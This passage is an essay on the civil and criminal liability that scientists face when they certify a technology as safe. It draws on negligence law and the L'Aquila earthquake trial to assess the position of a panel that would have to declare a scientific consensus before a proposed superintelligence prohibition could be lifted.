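# The legal and personal risks of scientists who certify a technology as safe

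## What it means to certify something as safe, and how a certifier can be held responsible

People fly in aircraft, take medicines and live below dams partly because experts have examined these things and declared them safe. If an expert is wrong and people die, prosecutors may bring charges, families may sue, and employers, parliaments and newspapers may also pursue the expert. How much this threatens scientists, and how it changes what they are willing to sign, is now a practical question for artificial intelligence because one proposal would make a technology's future depend on scientists agreeing that it is safe.

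The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the statement, governments should keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the launch, and its list of open letters showed 134,015 in 2026.

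Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, says in the institute's press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If Russell is right about what the signatories want, the condition for lifting the prohibition matters as much as the prohibition.

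Yet the Statement does not name a body, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, an academy or a regulator, to declare that the consensus exists, and it sets no threshold for "broad". Because the consensus would be spread over thousands of researchers, a government that wanted to lift the prohibition would need a survey, a committee's report or a certificate to cite, and some identifiable group of people would have to sign it.

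A later American bill comes closer to naming the certifiers. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, two members of the US Congress, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would create a federal agency to enforce a ban on superintelligence, advised by a board of AI experts. Work on other advanced AI would stop until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Their summary of the bill lists a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who breaks the ban. The summary contains no condition for ending the ban, and no rule on what happens to a reviewer or board member whose judgment proves wrong.

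### Advising, certifying and deciding

Much of the confusion about experts' responsibility comes from treating advice, certification and decision as one job. They are fairly easy to tell apart in the case of a road bridge. A structural engineer examines the bridge for the county and reports that two girders have lost a tenth of their thickness to rust. This report is expert advice, an assessment that does not itself permit anything. An authorised inspector then signs a form stating that the bridge meets the national load standard for 40-tonne lorries. The form is a certification, which is a formal statement that something meets a safety standard, on which others rely when they decide to use it. The decision to keep the bridge open is made by the county's head of highways, who also has to consider the budget and the length of the detour.

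The inspector has the advantage of working to a load standard that somebody else wrote. There is no equivalent standard for superintelligence. "Safely and controllably" is an aspiration, so a body certifying against it would first have to decide what counts as passing. Its members could then be blamed for the standard as well as for the measurement.

In practice these jobs overlap. If the engineer remarks at a public meeting that the bridge looks fine, drivers will take the remark as clearance to cross. If the bridge falls, the head of highways will probably claim to have followed the experts. In October 2012, an Italian court convicted scientists over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though an appeal court later overturned most of the convictions. Later that month, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, proposed a project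 on advisers' responsibility and liability, as Sgard (2014) recounts in *Scientific Advice for Policymaking*. The resulting OECD paper, *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, describes scientists as increasingly visible and in many cases increasingly vulnerable.

The OECD's principles for a trustworthy advisory process include drawing a clear line between advising and deciding, and defining the legal role and potential liability of everyone involved before work starts. Both are sensible, but certification does not fit clearly on either side of that line. A certifier does not decide to open a bridge, but the bridge may not lawfully open without the certifier's approval. Advisory bodies usually think that their role ends once they have delivered the advice, according to OECD findings that Piotrowski reported for the news site SciDev.Net, but a court might see it differently.

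### What a certifier can lose

| Kind of exposure | Who brings it | What the expert stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | A public prosecutor | Liberty, and a clean record |
| Civil claim | Injured people, bereaved families, sometimes businesses | Damages and legal costs, unless an employer or insurer pays |
| Professional discipline | The body that licenses the profession | The right to practise |
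| Dismissal | The employer | Post and income |
| Political investigation | A parliament, minister or public inquiry | Months or years of work, and control over the public account |
| Loss of reputation | The press, colleagues, the public | Standing and future appointments |

In the strict sense, legal exposure covers the criminal and civil rows, including the cost of a case that the expert wins. The other four kinds of trouble can happen without a court case and often come sooner. One kind can also lead to another. A prosecutor can use an inquiry's findings as evidence, and an employer may dismiss an expert merely because newspapers have named them.

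Financial liability is the easiest risk for a certifier to transfer to someone else. After L'Aquila, the British government wrote a note on liability for its own scientists, the Government Office for Science's *Scientific advice to government* (2014). It explains that claimants usually sue the employer, which is legally responsible for its staff, rather than the individual. It tells the self-employed to insure themselves, and tells outside advisers to check the exact scope of any indemnity, meaning a promise by an employer, state or insurer to pay a person's legal costs and damages. But experts must serve any prison sentence themselves, and an indemnity does not restore a reputation.

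The note concludes that scientists who act honestly and with reasonable competence have "nothing to fear from the law of negligence". That fairly describes how cases ought to end, but a competent scientist can still spend years as a defendant before winning.

### What a court looks for

Negligence is the failure to take the care that the law requires of someone in a given role. The elements of a negligence claim are similar across countries, though the details differ. In English law, according to the Government Office for Science, an injured person must show that the scientist owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, that the loss was reasonably foreseeable, and that courts award compensation for that kind of loss.

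Claims against scientists often fail because the court finds no duty of care. Under the traditional test, a court imposes a duty if the harm was foreseeable, the two parties stood in a close enough relationship ("proximity"), and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court told judges to start from earlier decisions and keep the wider inquiry for novel situations, which would include a claim over a certified AI system.

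Two cases show how much liability depends on proximity. The Natural Environment Research Council, a British public body, surveyed well water in Bangladesh and tested it for most of the relevant poisons but not for arsenic. A man who fell ill with arsenic poisoning sued. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council owed no duty to Bangladesh's citizens because it had no control over their drinking water and no responsibility for it. In the other case, an air safety authority inspected an aircraft and verified that it was airworthy. The aircraft crashed, and the court found against the authority.

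Both bodies relied on scientific expertise, and both missed something that hurt people. But the water survey was a finding released to the public, whereas the airworthiness check covered one aircraft that particular people were going to fly in. Signing a certificate creates a closer relationship with the person harmed than publishing a finding does. However, the Government Office for Science warns that courts have ruled both ways in such cases and that the outcome depends heavily on the facts.

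English judges are reluctant to impose duties owed to an unlimited class of people, and the Government Office for Science doubts that a weather forecaster whose forecasts reach millions owes a duty to each listener. This reluctance would help a panel sued in a civil court for certifying superintelligence as safe, because its certification would affect everyone alive. But the panel could not plead that human extinction was unforeseeable, because the Statement's preamble lists it among the dangers.

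A certifier can be wrong without breaching their duty of care. The court compares the defendant with a reasonably competent member of the same profession, rank and specialism. Where experts disagree, a defendant may rely on a respected body of opinion if that opinion is logically defensible. This matters for the Statement because a certifier who acted on a real and broad consensus would already have a good part of a defence, unlike one who announced a consensus that was weaker than it appeared.

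Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Forecasters failed to predict the hurricane-force storm that struck southern England in October 1987, but the trees would have fallen even if the forecast had been perfect. An adviser can often make the same defence. If the head of highways would have kept the bridge open whatever the engineer wrote, the engineer's report did not cause the collapse. Even if the report played some part, another person's free choice can break the chain of causation. This defence is harder for a certifier to make when the law forbids use without a certificate. The Statement would put whoever declares the consensus in that position, because development could not lawfully resume until they declared it.

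Criminal courts, at least in Britain, require more than carelessness to convict a scientist over a death. In England, a jury can convict a scientist of gross negligence manslaughter only if it finds a breach of duty so bad in all the circumstances, given the risk of death, that it amounts to a crime. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Scottish prosecutors must show something closer to indifference, an "utter disregard" for the consequences. Organisations can also be charged with corporate manslaughter, which is punished by a fine and does not apply to individuals. Some other countries punish ordinary negligence when it causes death.

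Liability depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the gravity of the fault. A civil claimant has to prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges tell juries that they must be sure. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a bridge collapsed because of a crack the inspector missed. A civil court can find causation proved, but a criminal court must acquit the inspector of manslaughter. The inspector can therefore be acquitted and still be held liable to the victims' families.

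### Two ways of being wrong

An inspector can clear something unsafe (a false clearance) or refuse to clear something safe (a false refusal). As long as the evidence is imperfect, an inspector who guards harder against one mistake will make more of the other. If five of a hundred bridges are dangerous, a very strict inspector might close thirty, including all five dangerous ones and twenty-five sound ones. A lenient inspector might close only four, three of them dangerous, and leave the other two dangerous bridges open.

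When a certified structure collapses, a coroner can identify the dead, and their families can hire a lawyer. The lawyer can present the signed form and the broken girder as evidence. Each element that a court looks for can be tied to a person or a document.

The twenty-five needless closures hurt people too, but the harm is very hard to trace. Ambulances take longer, and over several years a few patients die who would have lived. Nobody can tell which ones, because each was gravely ill and might have died on the shorter route anyway. Their families do not suspect that a bridge inspector's decision played a part, and even if they did, they could not show that the patient would have lived had the bridge been open. The harm may be as large as that of a collapse, or larger, without leading to a lawsuit or a news story.

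The exceptions mostly involve the people who wanted permission. The Government Office for Science describes a food safety officer who threatened to close a guesthouse unless its owners carried out certain works. The owners paid for the work, discovered that 90% of it had been unnecessary, and won their case against both the officer and the local authority. Such cases are hard to win because courts seldom compensate purely financial losses, and another business failed to recover what it had lost through a health and safety inspector's enforcement action. Still, a refused applicant knows about the refusal and can appeal, lobby or complain to the press. The people who would have used the product usually can't do any of this, because they don't know that they would have used it.

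Signatories disagree about how many people would be harmed by a mistaken refusal to certify superintelligence as safe. Several whom Hardin quotes expect that little would be lost. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, calls superintelligence unnecessary and thinks that controllable AI tools can deliver the benefits more reliably. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, acknowledges that advances in frontier AI could lead to solutions to major global challenges. If some of those solutions are medical and only the prohibited systems could find them in time, patients would die because of a mistaken refusal, and neither they nor their doctors would ever learn that a treatment had been possible.

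## The L'Aquila earthquake trial, 2009 to 2015

The L'Aquila case, which prompted the OECD's work on advisers' liability, is probably the best-known prosecution of scientists over a judgment about public safety. Six of the defendants were scientists who attended a one-hour meeting, and the seventh was a government official who told a television channel that there was no danger. None of them had signed a certificate. Three courts had to decide whether the scientists shared responsibility for the official's statement.

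### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Imperiale and Vanclay date the first tremors around L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy, to October 2008 (*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, 2019). The tremors became more frequent over the winter. Crispi counts about fifty in January 2009, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March (*Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, 2018). Seismologists call such a sequence a swarm. Cracks opened in buildings, schools often closed as a precaution, and the city had no civil protection plan.

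Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, added to the anxiety by predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Mainstream seismologists do not accept this method. On the morning of 30 March, the region's civil protection office tried to calm people by announcing that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, struck that afternoon.

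Guido Bertolaso, who headed the Department of Civil Protection, was furious about the announcement. In a telephone call that investigators intercepted, he told Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection, that her staff must never promise an end to earthquakes. In the same call, he said he would send the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila to "shut up any imbecile" and calm people's worries. He described their meeting there as "more of a media move". The scientists, he said, would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy, so the big one would never come.

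The experts came from the Major Risks Commission, the department's scientific advisory body. The Procura della Repubblica di L'Aquila's *Memoria del P.M.*, the prosecutors' written brief, reproduces the commission's rules. It had 21 members, needed ten of them for a valid meeting, and normally met at the department's headquarters with ten days' notice, or one day in an emergency. On the evening of 30 March, the department faxed an invitation to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day. Four members came:

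- Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's deputy president
- Enzo Boschi, the head of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV)
- Gian Michele Calvi, an earthquake engineer
- Claudio Eva, a geophysicist

Two other scientists attended by invitation: Giulio Selvaggi, director of the National Earthquake Centre, and Mauro Dolce, head of the department's seismic risk office. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, opened the meeting.

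The meeting lasted from 18:30 to 19:30 on 31 March. Imperiale and Vanclay reconstruct the discussion from the minutes and the trial record. The scientists agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes, that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger, and that they had done little damage so far. The minutes describe a shock like the great earthquake of 1703 as improbable in the short term, though impossible to rule out absolutely. Stati asked whether she and the mayor should pay attention to the people who were spreading alarm. Barberi answered that no instrument could predict an earthquake, but that L'Aquila lay in a seismic area where a big one would come sooner or later, and the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Nobody asked the region's civil protection chief, who was present, about emergency plans. Stati closed by thanking the scientists for statements that would allow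 her to reassure the public.

Barberi, De Bernardinis, Stati and the mayor held a press conference straight after the meeting. But the news programmes broadcast an interview that De Bernardinis had recorded with a local channel a few hours before the meeting. He called the swarm normal, said there was no danger, and suggested that people could have a glass of Montepulciano instead of worrying. He claimed that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because of a continuous discharge of energy.

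Julia Rosen reported in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, that most experts consider De Bernardinis's reassurances false. His argument about energy was the one Bertolaso had made on the telephone the day before. The formal minutes, which include a caveat about 1703, are dated 6 April.

Two tremors of about magnitude 4 shook L'Aquila, at 22:48 on 5 April and 00:39 on 6 April. At 03:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed much of the city, killed 309 people, injured about 1,600 and left some 80,000 homeless.

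### The charge

A local lawyer filed a complaint in August 2009, and in June 2010 the prosecutor Alfredo Rossini charged all seven men. The trial opened in September 2011.

The prosecutors alleged that the seven had assessed the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way, despite their legal duties of forecasting and prevention, and had given the authorities and the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information about how dangerous the swarm was. The prosecutors said this conduct had induced people to stay indoors on the night of 6 April, and that they died when their homes collapsed. Much of the world's press instead reported that Italy was trying scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

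The prosecutors charged the seven men with negligent manslaughter and negligent injury. Italy is one of the countries that punish ordinary negligence when it causes death, so the prosecutors did not have to show the extreme carelessness that an English jury would look for. They also charged the men with negligent cooperation, which joined the seven together. The brief describes all of them as members of the commission, although De Bernardinis, Selvaggi and Dolce were not on its list of members. This mattered because, if the seven had acted as one body, the scientists could be held responsible for De Bernardinis's interview.

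The prosecutors' list of victims covered only a small part of the death toll. It was limited to people who they thought they could prove had acted differently that night because of the reassurance. Their brief listed 32 dead, from a boy not yet two years old to a woman of 82, and the number had fallen to 29 by the verdict.

### How a reassurance could cause a death

An adviser can usually point out that somebody else made the decision. At L'Aquila, the victims themselves had decided to stay indoors, so the prosecutors had to prove what Italian lawyers call psychic causation, in which a statement changes how a person thinks and acts, and the action leads to harm.

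Their main witness on this point was Antonello Ciccozzi, a cultural anthropologist. His *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi* (2014) describes a local tradition of leaving the house after a severe shock. Parents had passed it on to their children because experience suggested that a stronger shock might soon follow. He argues that some people died because they believed the story about the energy drain and no longer followed the tradition. De Bernardinis had said that he did not expect the tremors to grow. The two tremors that night were no stronger than the one on 30 March, so he seemed to be right.

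Since the Court of Cassation's *Franzese* judgment of 2002, Italian criminal courts have needed one of two things to find that conduct caused harm: a scientific law linking that kind of conduct to that kind of harm, or a reliable generalisation from common experience. They must then check it against the facts of the case. Ciccozzi offered the theory of social representations as the scientific law. It holds that people facing an unfamiliar threat take their understanding of it from authoritative institutions, above all science. The trial court accepted the theory as a scientific law, while conceding that the probabilities involved were low. As a fallback, it said that common sense would have led to the same result.

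For each victim, the judges had to decide from the testimony of relatives and friends whether the person had found the message reassuring, whether it had been decisive in keeping them indoors, and whether they would otherwise have stayed outside until the main shock. The last question was hard to answer because someone who went out after the tremor at 00:39 would have had to stay out for nearly three hours on a night in early April.

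The defence replied that the victims were free to decide for themselves, and that a free decision breaks the chain of causation. The trial court rejected this because the information was incomplete and untrue, so a choice based on it was not really free. Alessandra Galluccio, a legal scholar whom Crispi quotes, objects that this confuses fault with causation. A true statement can make people stay at home just as effectively as a false one, and the speaker's carelessness is relevant to fault but not to whether the words influenced anyone. Her point seems right, but it defeats only the court's reasoning. The defence's argument still fails, since a person can choose freely and still have been persuaded.

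The appeal judges rejected the theory of social representations because nobody had tested it in a way that could have refuted it, its error rate was unknown, and it lacked adequate scientific validation. Crispi adds that Ciccozzi had based his account of the victims' behaviour on testimony from the same case, so using it as a scientific law to decide that case was circular. But the judges kept the common-sense version, that people generally take notice when a public authority, apparently backed by scientists, tells them about a danger.

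Starting from that generalisation, the judges looked for three things in each victim's history: an established habit of going outside after tremors, direct exposure to De Bernardinis's words, and a change of behaviour afterwards. They convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the deaths and acquitted him over the other 16, most likely because the evidence about those 16 people did not show all three. The Court of Cassation approved the method and insisted that courts could not convict anyone on the basis of a general tendency to believe officials, without proof about the particular person who died.

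This test is workable, but it depends on memories that witnesses formed after a catastrophe, and the courts had no better source. A bereaved father, for example, has strong emotional reasons to remember that his daughter used to run outside and that she mentioned the television interview.

### Three courts, two outcomes

On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven men and sentenced each to six years in prison. He also banned them from public office for life and ordered them to pay damages. On 10 November 2014, three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. On 20 November 2015, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, rejected every remaining appeal, which made the acquittals final.

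| Issue | Trial court, 2012 | Court of Appeal, 2014 | Court of Cassation, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the meeting | A proper commission meeting with a public role | Not an official meeting: too few members, irregular summons | Irregular, but this made no difference to the scientists' duty |
| Duty of the scientists | To help prevent harm and inform the public | To advise the department | To give technical and scientific advice |
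| Standard of care | A complete risk assessment, including weak buildings and exposed people | Scientifically correct analysis | Use of the best available scientific knowledge |
| Public communication | All seven answered for it | Only the department and De Bernardinis answered for it | Same as the Court of Appeal |

The status of the meeting decided how the courts examined the evidence. Billi treated the seven as one body, so each was responsible for anything the others had said. The appeal judges considered the meeting informal and examined each scientist's statements separately. The Court of Cassation's position is more useful to other advisers because it does not depend on how many members attended. Under it, experts who advise informally must still be competent, but they do not take on the duties of the department that consults them.

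The courts disagreed most sharply about the standard of care. Billi accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or strength of an earthquake, but held that the scientists could still have assessed the risk, which also depends on how many people live in an area and how well their houses are built. Engineers can estimate what a shock of a given strength would do to a building without knowing when it will come, so Crispi and other critics go too far when they ask how anyone could foresee the damage without foreseeing the shock. The Court of Appeal and the Court of Cassation answered Billi better by pointing out that everyone at the meeting had known for at least 20 years that L'Aquila's buildings were weak, and that repeating this would not have shown that week to be more dangerous than any other.

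Billi also held the defendants to the standard of their own exceptional expertise, which he treated as common to the whole group. He appointed no independent experts to advise him on what seismologists could have known. Unlike Billi, the appeal judges asked whether a competent scientist could have reached a different assessment on 31 March, and they found no evidence of this. They concluded that the scientists' opinions were correct and found nothing reassuring in them.

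Billi and the higher courts applied the same 1992 law, which requires the civil protection service to forecast and prevent disasters but does not say how. Billi read it as a set of rules that the scientists had broken, but the higher courts held that nobody can break a rule that does not require any specific conduct. The vague wording therefore supported a six-year sentence in one court and an acquittal in the next, and the scientists could hardly have known beforehand which reading would prevail.

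They might have fared worse under an older precedent. After landslides killed people at Sarno in 1998, the Court of Cassation held that a responsible official must assume the most destructive development possible. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), the legal scholar Domenico Notaro welcomes the court's retreat from this standard in the L'Aquila judgment. He doubts that it went far enough, because judges may still treat a danger as foreseeable when the science behind it is uncertain. Under the Sarno standard, an adviser in an earthquake zone could never call a swarm harmless without legal risk. A panel asked to certify superintelligence as safe would be in a similar position, since the worst outcome is human extinction and no available evidence excludes it.

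### Why only De Bernardinis remained guilty

The law made the Department of Civil Protection responsible for informing the public, and De Bernardinis spoke for the department. In a television interview, he made a scientifically wrong claim and attributed it to scientists whose meeting had not yet begun. He did not correct it at the press conference. Because the interview was televised, witnesses could testify that a particular victim had seen it. The prosecutors had no comparable link between a victim and anything Eva or Calvi said in a closed room.

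Billi had held that the scientists should have corrected the department's misleading statements. The appeal judges found no proof that the scientists knew the department intended to make a public statement. This is the least convincing part of their reasoning, because Stati ended the meeting by saying that she would now reassure the public at the press conference, which Barberi then attended. But by then the scientists had given their opinions and the damaging interview had been recorded.

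The six scientists were acquitted on the defence that they had advised a department, which had the duty to speak to the public. A panel that certifies a technology could not easily use this defence, because it issues its own public statement. Its legal position would be closer to that of De Bernardinis than to that of the six.

De Bernardinis's sentence is suspended, so he will serve it only if he commits another crime. Imperiale and Vanclay report that the appeal court also removed the order to pay compensation, leaving him with legal costs. Bertolaso, who had planned the reassurance, stood trial separately. Prosecutors twice asked to drop the case, but the victims' families objected, and the chief prosecutor's office took it over and asked for a three-year sentence. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported his acquittal that September. The judge accepted that Bertolaso had inspired the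 meeting.

### Science on trial, or professional neglect

More than 5,000 scientists signed a petition supporting the defendants, arguing that it was unreasonable to expect more of science. The 2012 verdict alarmed many more scientists and prompted resignations from the commission. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, said fear of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

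Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues (2015), in *The L'Aquila trial*, make the scientific case against the verdict in more detail. They argue that the judge misused seismological findings by suggesting that the defendants should have used them to predict a large earthquake. If so, the trial punished a failure to predict, even if that was not the charge. They also argue that the reassuring message came neither from the meeting nor from INGV's official reports. They worked at INGV, which Boschi had led, so they were defending colleagues. But the order of events supports their second point, since Bertolaso and De Bernardinis had both used the energy argument before the meeting.

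The charge was muddled in places. According to it, the defendants said both that forecasts are impossible and "the exact opposite", that no forecast has a scientific basis, but these are the same claim. It is also consistent to call a large earthquake unlikely while admitting that nobody can predict one, because the long gaps between past earthquakes are evidence about the odds of another but provide little evidence about its date.

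*The L'Aquila Seven* (Alemanno and Lauta, 2014), written before the appeal, introduced a special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* that rejected the claim that science was on trial. In their reading, the trial court held the seven responsible for "what they knew, but did not tell", which was that a small risk of a major earthquake remained, and for underestimating that risk, which leading seismologists should have known was larger. Lauta states in his contribution that disasters no longer excuse professional neglect.

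The appeal judges rejected the accusation that the scientists had underestimated the risk, because they found no evidence for a different assessment. The accusation that the scientists stayed silent in public is stronger. They told the officials at the meeting that they could not exclude a large earthquake, but the public heard only that there was no danger. Whether the scientists are to blame depends on whether they had a duty to make sure the public heard their caveat. The higher courts said that the law imposed no such duty, but that does not settle whether a conscientious scientist would have telephoned a newspaper.

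Imperiale and Vanclay, writing after the final judgment, still blame the scientists, though they blame the institutions more. They call the meeting a political stunt and accuse some of those present of "callousness and sycophancy". Their most damaging evidence is that Barberi and Dolce each telephoned Bertolaso that evening to report that the meeting had gone "as instructed". They also argue that a proper assessment would have covered housing, emergency plans and what residents already knew about their own buildings, as international guidelines on disasters had recommended for over 15 years. They say the courts could acquit only because Italian regulations never defined what a risk assessment should contain.

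This is a persuasive criticism of the meeting but a much weaker case for convicting six people of manslaughter, because the evidence against Barberi and Dolce does not apply to Eva, Calvi or Selvaggi. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution on appeal, still thought all the defendants were liable and called it "simplistic" to place the whole responsibility for communication on De Bernardinis and his department.

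Boschi accepted part of the critics' account. In *Noi scienziati siamo stati usati io la gente non l'avrei rassicurata* (Caporale, 2014), an interview given on the day of his acquittal, he said that the scientists had been used and that he would not have reassured people. The remaining disagreement is whether experts who let officials use them are victims of the arrangement or partly responsible for it.

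### The civil courts and the victims' own conduct

In the criminal case, the fact that people stayed indoors counted against De Bernardinis. Civil judges have since counted it against the dead.

In October 2022, a L'Aquila judge, Monica Croci, ruled on a suit for damages brought by relatives of 24 people who died when a six-storey building in via Campo di Fossa collapsed. She found the victims 30% responsible for their own deaths and reduced the compensation, NDTV reported. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) quotes the ruling, which called staying in bed after two tremors that evening "objectively" incautious. The defendants were the builder and government ministries, and the case did not concern the commission's advice, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, giudice taglia risarcimento*.

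The advice was still relevant to whether the victims had been careless. In ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims* (2022), Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose child died in the earthquake, asked how a judge could say that the young people should have been outside "when everyone remembers the reassurances". Her objection was reasonable, because the Court of Cassation had already accepted that an official's words persuaded some residents to give up the precaution that the civil judge blamed others for neglecting.

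Families who sued the government directly over those words have had mixed results. In a case that began in 2010, a civil court ordered the government to pay compensation, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. The judge accepted that De Bernardinis's statements could influence residents, then asked whether the evidence showed that they had influenced the particular people who died.

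The families of seven students lost a similar case in 2022, and the L'Aquila appeal court upheld the ruling in July 2024. The judges cleared the prime minister's office of blame and cited the students' imprudence, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). They also ordered the relatives to pay about €14,000 in legal costs. The Court of Cassation does not seem to have ruled on the students' case since.

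## What Italian experts and lawmakers did after the L'Aquila verdict

The day after Judge Billi convicted the seven L'Aquila defendants, Luciano Maiani, a physicist who had once run the particle physics laboratory CERN, resigned as president of the Major Risks Commission. He called the verdict "a big mistake". "This is the end of scientists giving consultations to the state," he told the newspaper Corriere della Sera, according to RNZ. Three other members of the commission and an official of the Department of Civil Protection resigned with him. Delaney (2012), in *5 Italian officials quit in protest over convictions tied to quake warning*, reported that Maiani resigned because the commission could no longer "work in serenity". Officials at the department feared that years of progress in preventing disasters would be lost, and that the department would go back to rescuing people afterwards.

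Maiani predicted that experts would fall silent. Others have since argued that the verdict had the opposite effect, and that experts who stayed in their posts began to warn too readily because they would not go to prison if no earthquake came. Either reaction would make sense. Galluccio (2014) treats the link between the defendants' statements and the deaths as one of the fundamental steps in the first judgment, so an expert who feared the same treatment could stay silent or avoid giving reassurance. But if both silence and alarm count as proof of fear, almost any behaviour will seem to confirm it, so the two claims need to be tested separately.

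### Whether scientists stopped advising

Italian experts continued to advise the Civil Protection Department after the verdict. In December 2012, two months later, the department consulted the commission and raised the alert level at Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic area west of Naples, from green to yellow. By January 2017 the commission had a new president, Sergio Bertolucci, another physicist who had held a senior post at CERN. The Civil Protection Code of 2018, issued under powers delegated by Parliament, kept the commission as the department's scientific adviser. A decree had reorganised the commission into sections for different hazards in 2011, before the verdict.

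Taken literally, Maiani's prediction was therefore wrong, but a weaker version could still be true. Some good scientists may have declined to join the commission, and those who joined may have spoken more guardedly. Neither effect would show up in a list of members and meetings.

The commission became more willing to state bad news in public. In January 2017, after four earthquakes above magnitude 5 struck central Italy in one day, it announced that neighbouring faults could still produce earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7. In 2009, the scientists' caveat about a large earthquake had not reached the public. If the trial helped cause this change, it improved the advice. Fear of blame and a sense of duty would both lead an expert to publish the caveat, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive was responsible.

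### The Garfagnana and Campotosto alarms

On 25 January 2013 a magnitude 4.8 shock hit Garfagnana, a mountain valley in northern Tuscany with a history of destructive earthquakes. On the evening of 31 January, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, the authorities passed on a warning that more shocks were possible, and mayors told people to leave their homes. Many spent the night in cars or public shelters, but no earthquake came.

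Almost the same thing had happened in the same valley in January 1985, when the civil protection minister, Giuseppe Zamberletti, told people to leave their homes after a moderate tremor. No earthquake came then either. The later episode looks like a direct reaction to L'Aquila, where people had died because they stayed indoors, but fear of prosecution for reassuring the public cannot explain the 1985 alarm, because nobody had yet prosecuted an Italian scientist for that. Prosecutors reportedly looked into whether Zamberletti had committed the offence of raising a false alarm. If they did, an Italian official could get into legal trouble for warning as well as for reassuring, though the penalties are hardly comparable.

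The 2013 alarm also involved several groups. Seismologists described a possibility, the department and the region relayed it, and mayors turned it into an instruction. Even if someone acted defensively, that person was not necessarily a scientist. A mayor who receives an official warning at night has a reason to act on it, since the mayor would have to explain ignoring it.

The second alarm concerned the dams at Campotosto, a reservoir in the mountains north of L'Aquila. Shortly after the January 2017 earthquakes, Bertolucci said in an interview that one of the dams stood on a fault that had partly reactivated. He raised the possibility of another Vajont, the Italian reservoir where a landslide in 1963 sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people. The remark caused alarm, and he quickly withdrew it, explaining that there was no imminent danger.

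This is weak evidence of defensive behaviour, because someone who wanted a record of having warned the public would have left the warning in place. The retraction suggests that alarming people also has bad consequences for the person who does it, and that Bertolucci began to face them within hours. The legal threat was also much smaller by January 2017 than on the night of the Garfagnana alarm, because the Court of Cassation had made the scientists' acquittals final.

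Two episodes can't show whether Italian experts now warn too often. A proper study would take every comparable swarm of tremors before and after 2012, including forgotten ones that prompted no warning, and count how often the authorities issued one. Even a clear increase might not be due to the trial, because the deaths at L'Aquila alone might have made seismologists more cautious. The best way to separate the two causes would be to compare the years between the convictions and the acquittals with the years that followed, when the threat of prison had receded but the memory of the deaths remained. However, the convictions stood for only about two years, which leaves a short period to study.

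Campi Flegrei offers some recent evidence that experts don't always over-warn. Strong earthquake swarms shook the area in 2023 and 2024, and a magnitude 4.4 shock in May 2024 forced many residents out of damaged buildings. The Civil Protection Department kept the alert level at yellow, although an adviser who cared only about avoiding blame for deaths would have pressed for orange, the next level. Under the emergency plan, orange means evacuating hospitals and prisons, so raising the level by mistake would harm identifiable patients and anger their families. Experts seem less inclined to raise an alarm to protect themselves when the alarm would visibly harm people.

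An advisory commission can protect itself by adding that a large earthquake remains possible, and its advice is still useful. But if a panel asked to certify superintelligence as safe added that catastrophe remains possible, it would cast doubt on its own certificate.

### The mayors who suspended civil protection work

The clearest Italian example of people withdrawing their services because of criminal liability comes from a group of mayors. On 17 April 2025 the assembly of the Comunità collinare del Friuli, an association of municipalities in the north-east, resolved that its mayors would immediately suspend all work by their local volunteer civil protection groups, except training and school visits. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (2026), the government's original bill with its explanatory report, quotes the resolution at length as a reason for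 legislating.

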